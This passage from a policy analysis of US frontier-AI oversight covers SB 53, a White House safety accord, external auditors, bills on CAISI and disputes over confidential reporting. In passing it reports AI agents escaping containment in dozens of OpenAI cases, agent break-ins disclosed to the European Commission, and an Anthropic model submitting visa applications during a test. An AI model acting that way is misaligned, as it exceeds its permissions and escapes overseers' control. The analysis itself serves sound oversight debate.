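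But no such office exists. BIS never adopted its reporting rule, and developers can withdraw from their agreements with CAISI. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the FBI or the White House. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not name them publicly.

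State laws can meanwhile show which reports are worth having. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, including federal policy. SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face attack is already useful evidence. If Congress had copied the law in 2025 and barred states from going further, the same gap would now apply nationwide. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned against adopting the law unchanged in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that transparency alone is not enough.

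Complying with several state laws adds a fairly small cost while the laws share a definition. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so they wouldn't have to run separate systems. Following one standard becomes harder if each state writes its own list of incidents to close the gap.

SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. The developer then does not have to report incidents to California. Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York. Because a guidance document is enough, CAISI could write a reporting standard without having the power to enforce it. If California designated that standard and a developer chose to follow it, failing to meet it would violate California law.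 California's option covers only incident reports, so developers would still send the state their quarterly summaries of internal use.

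## The White House accord, outside auditors and bills to give the center legal powers

The federal government has no reporting law like those of California and New York, and President Trump has ruled out regulating AI. In September 2026 he asked the largest companies to promise to check their own models and let outsiders check them too. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give CAISI a basis in law.

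### What the companies signed

On 29 September, after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has agreed to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

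Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four "layers" of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. This includes watching for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stopping models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

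As written, the accord covers more than the confidential review framework, whose benchmark measures only hacking ability. But Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) adds that it sets no consequences for a breach, and quotes law professor Kimberlee Weatherall's objection that companies can "define what counts as safety". Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators.

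The accord changed the administration's position on outside evaluators. According to Eastland, officials had distrusted them because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the force's head. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

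The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers, of which Sacks is a member. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which presumably includes audits.

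The Force's powers are unclear. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted in early October that nothing the White House had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force has since taken on part of that role. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. On 3 December the Force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on dates for the commitments.

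Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could give the accord some legal force. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken promise about privacy or security as deception. A company that advertised safety audits but never held any could face such action. But a company that held a superficial audit and described it accurately would probably avoid it.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter of executive discretion and secrecy. Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has cited finance as an example of regulators and industry working out risk models together.

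### The deadlines

The accord itself contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates agreed in December.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the work must be finished |
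| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How detailed the roadmap must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether all six companies adopt the same standards, and whether outsiders may read them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | What the committee does if it finds a breach |

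The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have written standards, which is awkward because an auditor normally compares what a company does with such a standard. An auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but would later be judging its own work.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, which it might do once or twice a year by reading logs and interviewing engineers. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that has companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, that would require continuous access to the models. The wording may just be loose, but a company could choose the cheaper reading.

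### What the auditors will see, and who will hear from them

The companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them. They will also decide what the auditors see, since the published terms don't give auditors a right to any particular record. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the published terms don't require the company to publish them or send them to the government. An official who wants to know what an auditor found will have to ask the company, since the auditor's contract will probably forbid the auditor to disclose it.

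Broad access would make the audits valuable. METR had fairly broad access when it examined four companies' internal models in early 2026. To assess how well a company contains its agents during tests, an auditor needs a record of every escape, including the harmless ones. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in more than 80 cases and made 27 of them public. An auditor would need the full list to judge whether containment was improving, because the public cases alone would let it do little more than check the company's announcements.

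Clayton's comparison with finance shows how much is missing. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but listed US companies must publish the auditor's opinion. The auditors follow accounting and auditing rules that their client did not write, and since the scandals of the early 2000s they have faced inspections themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is a good one. California had already adopted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

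The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns. Chatbot subscribers had already raised such concerns in a lawsuit over the companies' statements about slowing down. CAISI could reduce the problem by writing the standards itself, with the companies as advisers, and it already has a consortium for that kind of work. Eastland reports that some of the likely auditors have met with CAISI.

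Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press story what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Auditors could do some of the work, especially routine checks of a company's procedures, for which CAISI has too few staff. But they cannot easily replace government tests that rely on classified facts about weapons or foreign hackers. An auditor that works for one company also cannot tell officials how that company's model compares with its rivals' models.

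### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

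The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher whose job is to brief METR can still send it something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a sensible policy most strictly against its critics. OpenAI has reason to control what METR receives, because METR also works with rival developers and a careless email could expose a training method or a working jailbreak.

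Whoever is right, OpenAI employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and auditors could lose a lot of useful information. Written records show what a test was supposed to measure, but an engineer can explain that the team ran it on the wrong version of the model. If that engineer has to clear every answer with a lawyer, the auditor may never hear about the mistake.

An audit contract could reduce this problem by naming the staff whom the auditor may interview and allowing them to answer without prior approval. It could still bar them from sharing certain material, such as model weights. The accord's published terms do not require such a clause. California's whistleblower protection may not help either, because the recipients it covers do not include outside evaluators.

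### Three proposals for CAISI

Congress could make CAISI permanent without giving it power over developers, and two of the three main proposals would do roughly that.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Writes CAISI's existing work into law | Also makes CAISI the licensing body for auditors | Establishes a center in law to help develop voluntary best practices |
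| Money | $20 million | $100 million | No sum in the section on the center |
| Power to require information | No new power, but a study of whether CAISI needs more | Developers must have a licensed auditor | None |
| Place | NIST, with a study of moving it | Outside NIST but inside Commerce | NIST |
| Last reported stage | House Science Committee markup, June 2026 | Discussion draft, not introduced by mid-2026 | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February 2026 and sent to committee |

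Transformer says the AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI continue its present work with more stability. That might help it recruit staff and would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center. Some members wanted far more money, but a House rule keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill's $20 million is only modestly above this year's budget of about $15 million.

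Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the more ambitious Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million, more than the $84 million a year that the think tank IFP estimates the center needs. CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which would audit models. Developers would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations, whereas the accord's signers promised to fix the problems auditors find. Unlike the accord, the draft would give auditors a reason to resist a client who wanted a favorable report, because they could lose their licenses. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws too broadly for most Democrats, which Transformer says all but ended its chances in this Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

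The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced by two Republican and two Democratic senators, would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center. The center could use only public or "voluntarily provided" information and would gain no enforcement powers. It would again work on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick dropped from its tasks in 2025. The only annual report required by the bill's section on the center is about a consortium of outside advisers. The section does not require the center to publish test results, so officials could halt CAISI's public evaluations again, as they did in June 2026.

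Crowell & Moring also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in October that includes independent evaluation and rules for internal risk management.

### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much stronger powers than any of the three proposals would give CAISI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called in November for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

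The waiting period Amodei proposed would address a weakness of pre-deployment testing. A company can use a model internally for months before it plans a release, and CAISI may not see the model during that time. With the waiting period, officials could examine the model before it started to speed up the company's research. The 90-day pre-release government review that companies objected to in May would have delayed sales, whereas this wait would delay internal research.

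Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some force because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand a delay more easily than a company that is trying to catch up. But the plan covers frontier developers, so Anthropic and its largest rivals would bear most of the burden, at least at first. Congress could lower the risk by having civil servants write the tests and paying for the evaluators from public funds.

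### The effect of the elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A large package of defense and spending measures may still pass in December.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Trump's position is hard to predict. On the day of the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, but the text he signed says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. A bill that required audits and put CAISI into law would be easier for him to accept than one that let officials block training. The proposal to override state laws may fare worse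 than before, because most Democrats had already rejected the draft's version.

The new majority can obtain information without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas. The Democrats who wrote to Lutnick and other officials in August, apparently without a public answer, will be in the majority in their chambers. A committee could demand the secret review framework, CAISI's unpublished evaluations or an auditor's report. It could also obtain documents that developers gave CAISI in confidence, since FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. A developer that expects such a demand may volunteer less to CAISI.

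### Whether Commerce should examine the companies it promotes

Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. A Commerce Secretary who wants American models to sell abroad has a reason to dislike a report that one of them is easy to misuse. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because critics thought it could not do both honestly.

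There is less evidence that Commerce has changed CAISI's results. The center published a cost comparison that favored a Chinese model, and the pressure to stop publishing came at least partly from the White House. A developer might worry instead that CAISI's results could influence Commerce's decisions, because BIS is in the same department and can restrict a company's products. In June Lutnick used that power against Anthropic, whose models CAISI had tested.

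The Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it inside Commerce, which would solve neither problem. CAISI would still answer to a secretary who promotes the industry and controls its exports. It would also lose some of the protection that comes from belonging to a scientific agency with no regulatory duties. It might need new authority to sign CRADAs, because the law on those agreements applies to federal laboratories.

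Some members of Congress have considered other departments. The Energy Department has experts on nuclear weapons and powerful computers, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners. The Pentagon knows how models could be used in war, but it is a large potential customer and has been in an open dispute with Anthropic. The State Department's expertise is in diplomacy. An independent agency, with a director the president could not easily remove, would be freer from these interests, but it would need its own laboratories, security clearances and staff, and courts have recently been skeptical of limits on the president's power to remove officials.

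NIST is probably the least bad place for the center for the next few years, provided that a law gives the center a separate budget and a duty to publish. Those two measures would protect its findings better than moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department. If Congress later gives an agency the power to block training, the case for a separate regulator becomes much stronger.

### Candor and compulsion

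Companies may tell less to an agency that can punish them, because lawyers who review documents before they go to an enforcement agency usually take something out. In 2025 OpenAI volunteered sensitive material about its safeguards to government testers, but in 2026 California's attorney general complained that a subpoena to the company had produced little that was not already public. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since OpenAI faced a possible lawsuit in California and expected free help from the testers.

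A legal power can also make companies more forthcoming. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public, and they did so only days before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. Voluntary sharing depends on whether the company is willing and what its lawyers advise. A developer with alarming results has the strongest reason to withdraw from testing, and CAISI has no power to stop it.

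Aviation combines enforcement with confidential reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can penalize pilots, but since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA has agreed not to use most of these reports for enforcement. Congress could similarly require developers to report basic facts, such as incidents and the existence of new models, to a separate agency, and leave the more candid work on weaknesses to CAISI.

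The Senate bill contains part of such an arrangement. It would exempt from FOIA any content that a company deems confidential, without requiring the company to prove that it kept the information private or that release would do harm. Only the company and the center could have access to the content, though other agencies could receive "aggregated, deidentified information". These rules would prevent CAISI from giving BIS a developer's list of known jailbreaks as grounds for an export-control order, which current law does not.

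The limit is probably too strict. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped CAISI test o1, and the bill could keep such people from seeing a developer's confidential documents. A parallel rule for a testing program that NIST would run with the Energy Department limits access to the company and NIST, apparently excluding the Energy Department even though it would help run the tests. Removing names would also achieve little, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. If a developer's document showed that its model could shut down hospital networks, CAISI could not give CISA the details unless the company agreed. The bill needs an exception for urgent dangers, but a broader exception will make developers less willing to put information in writing.
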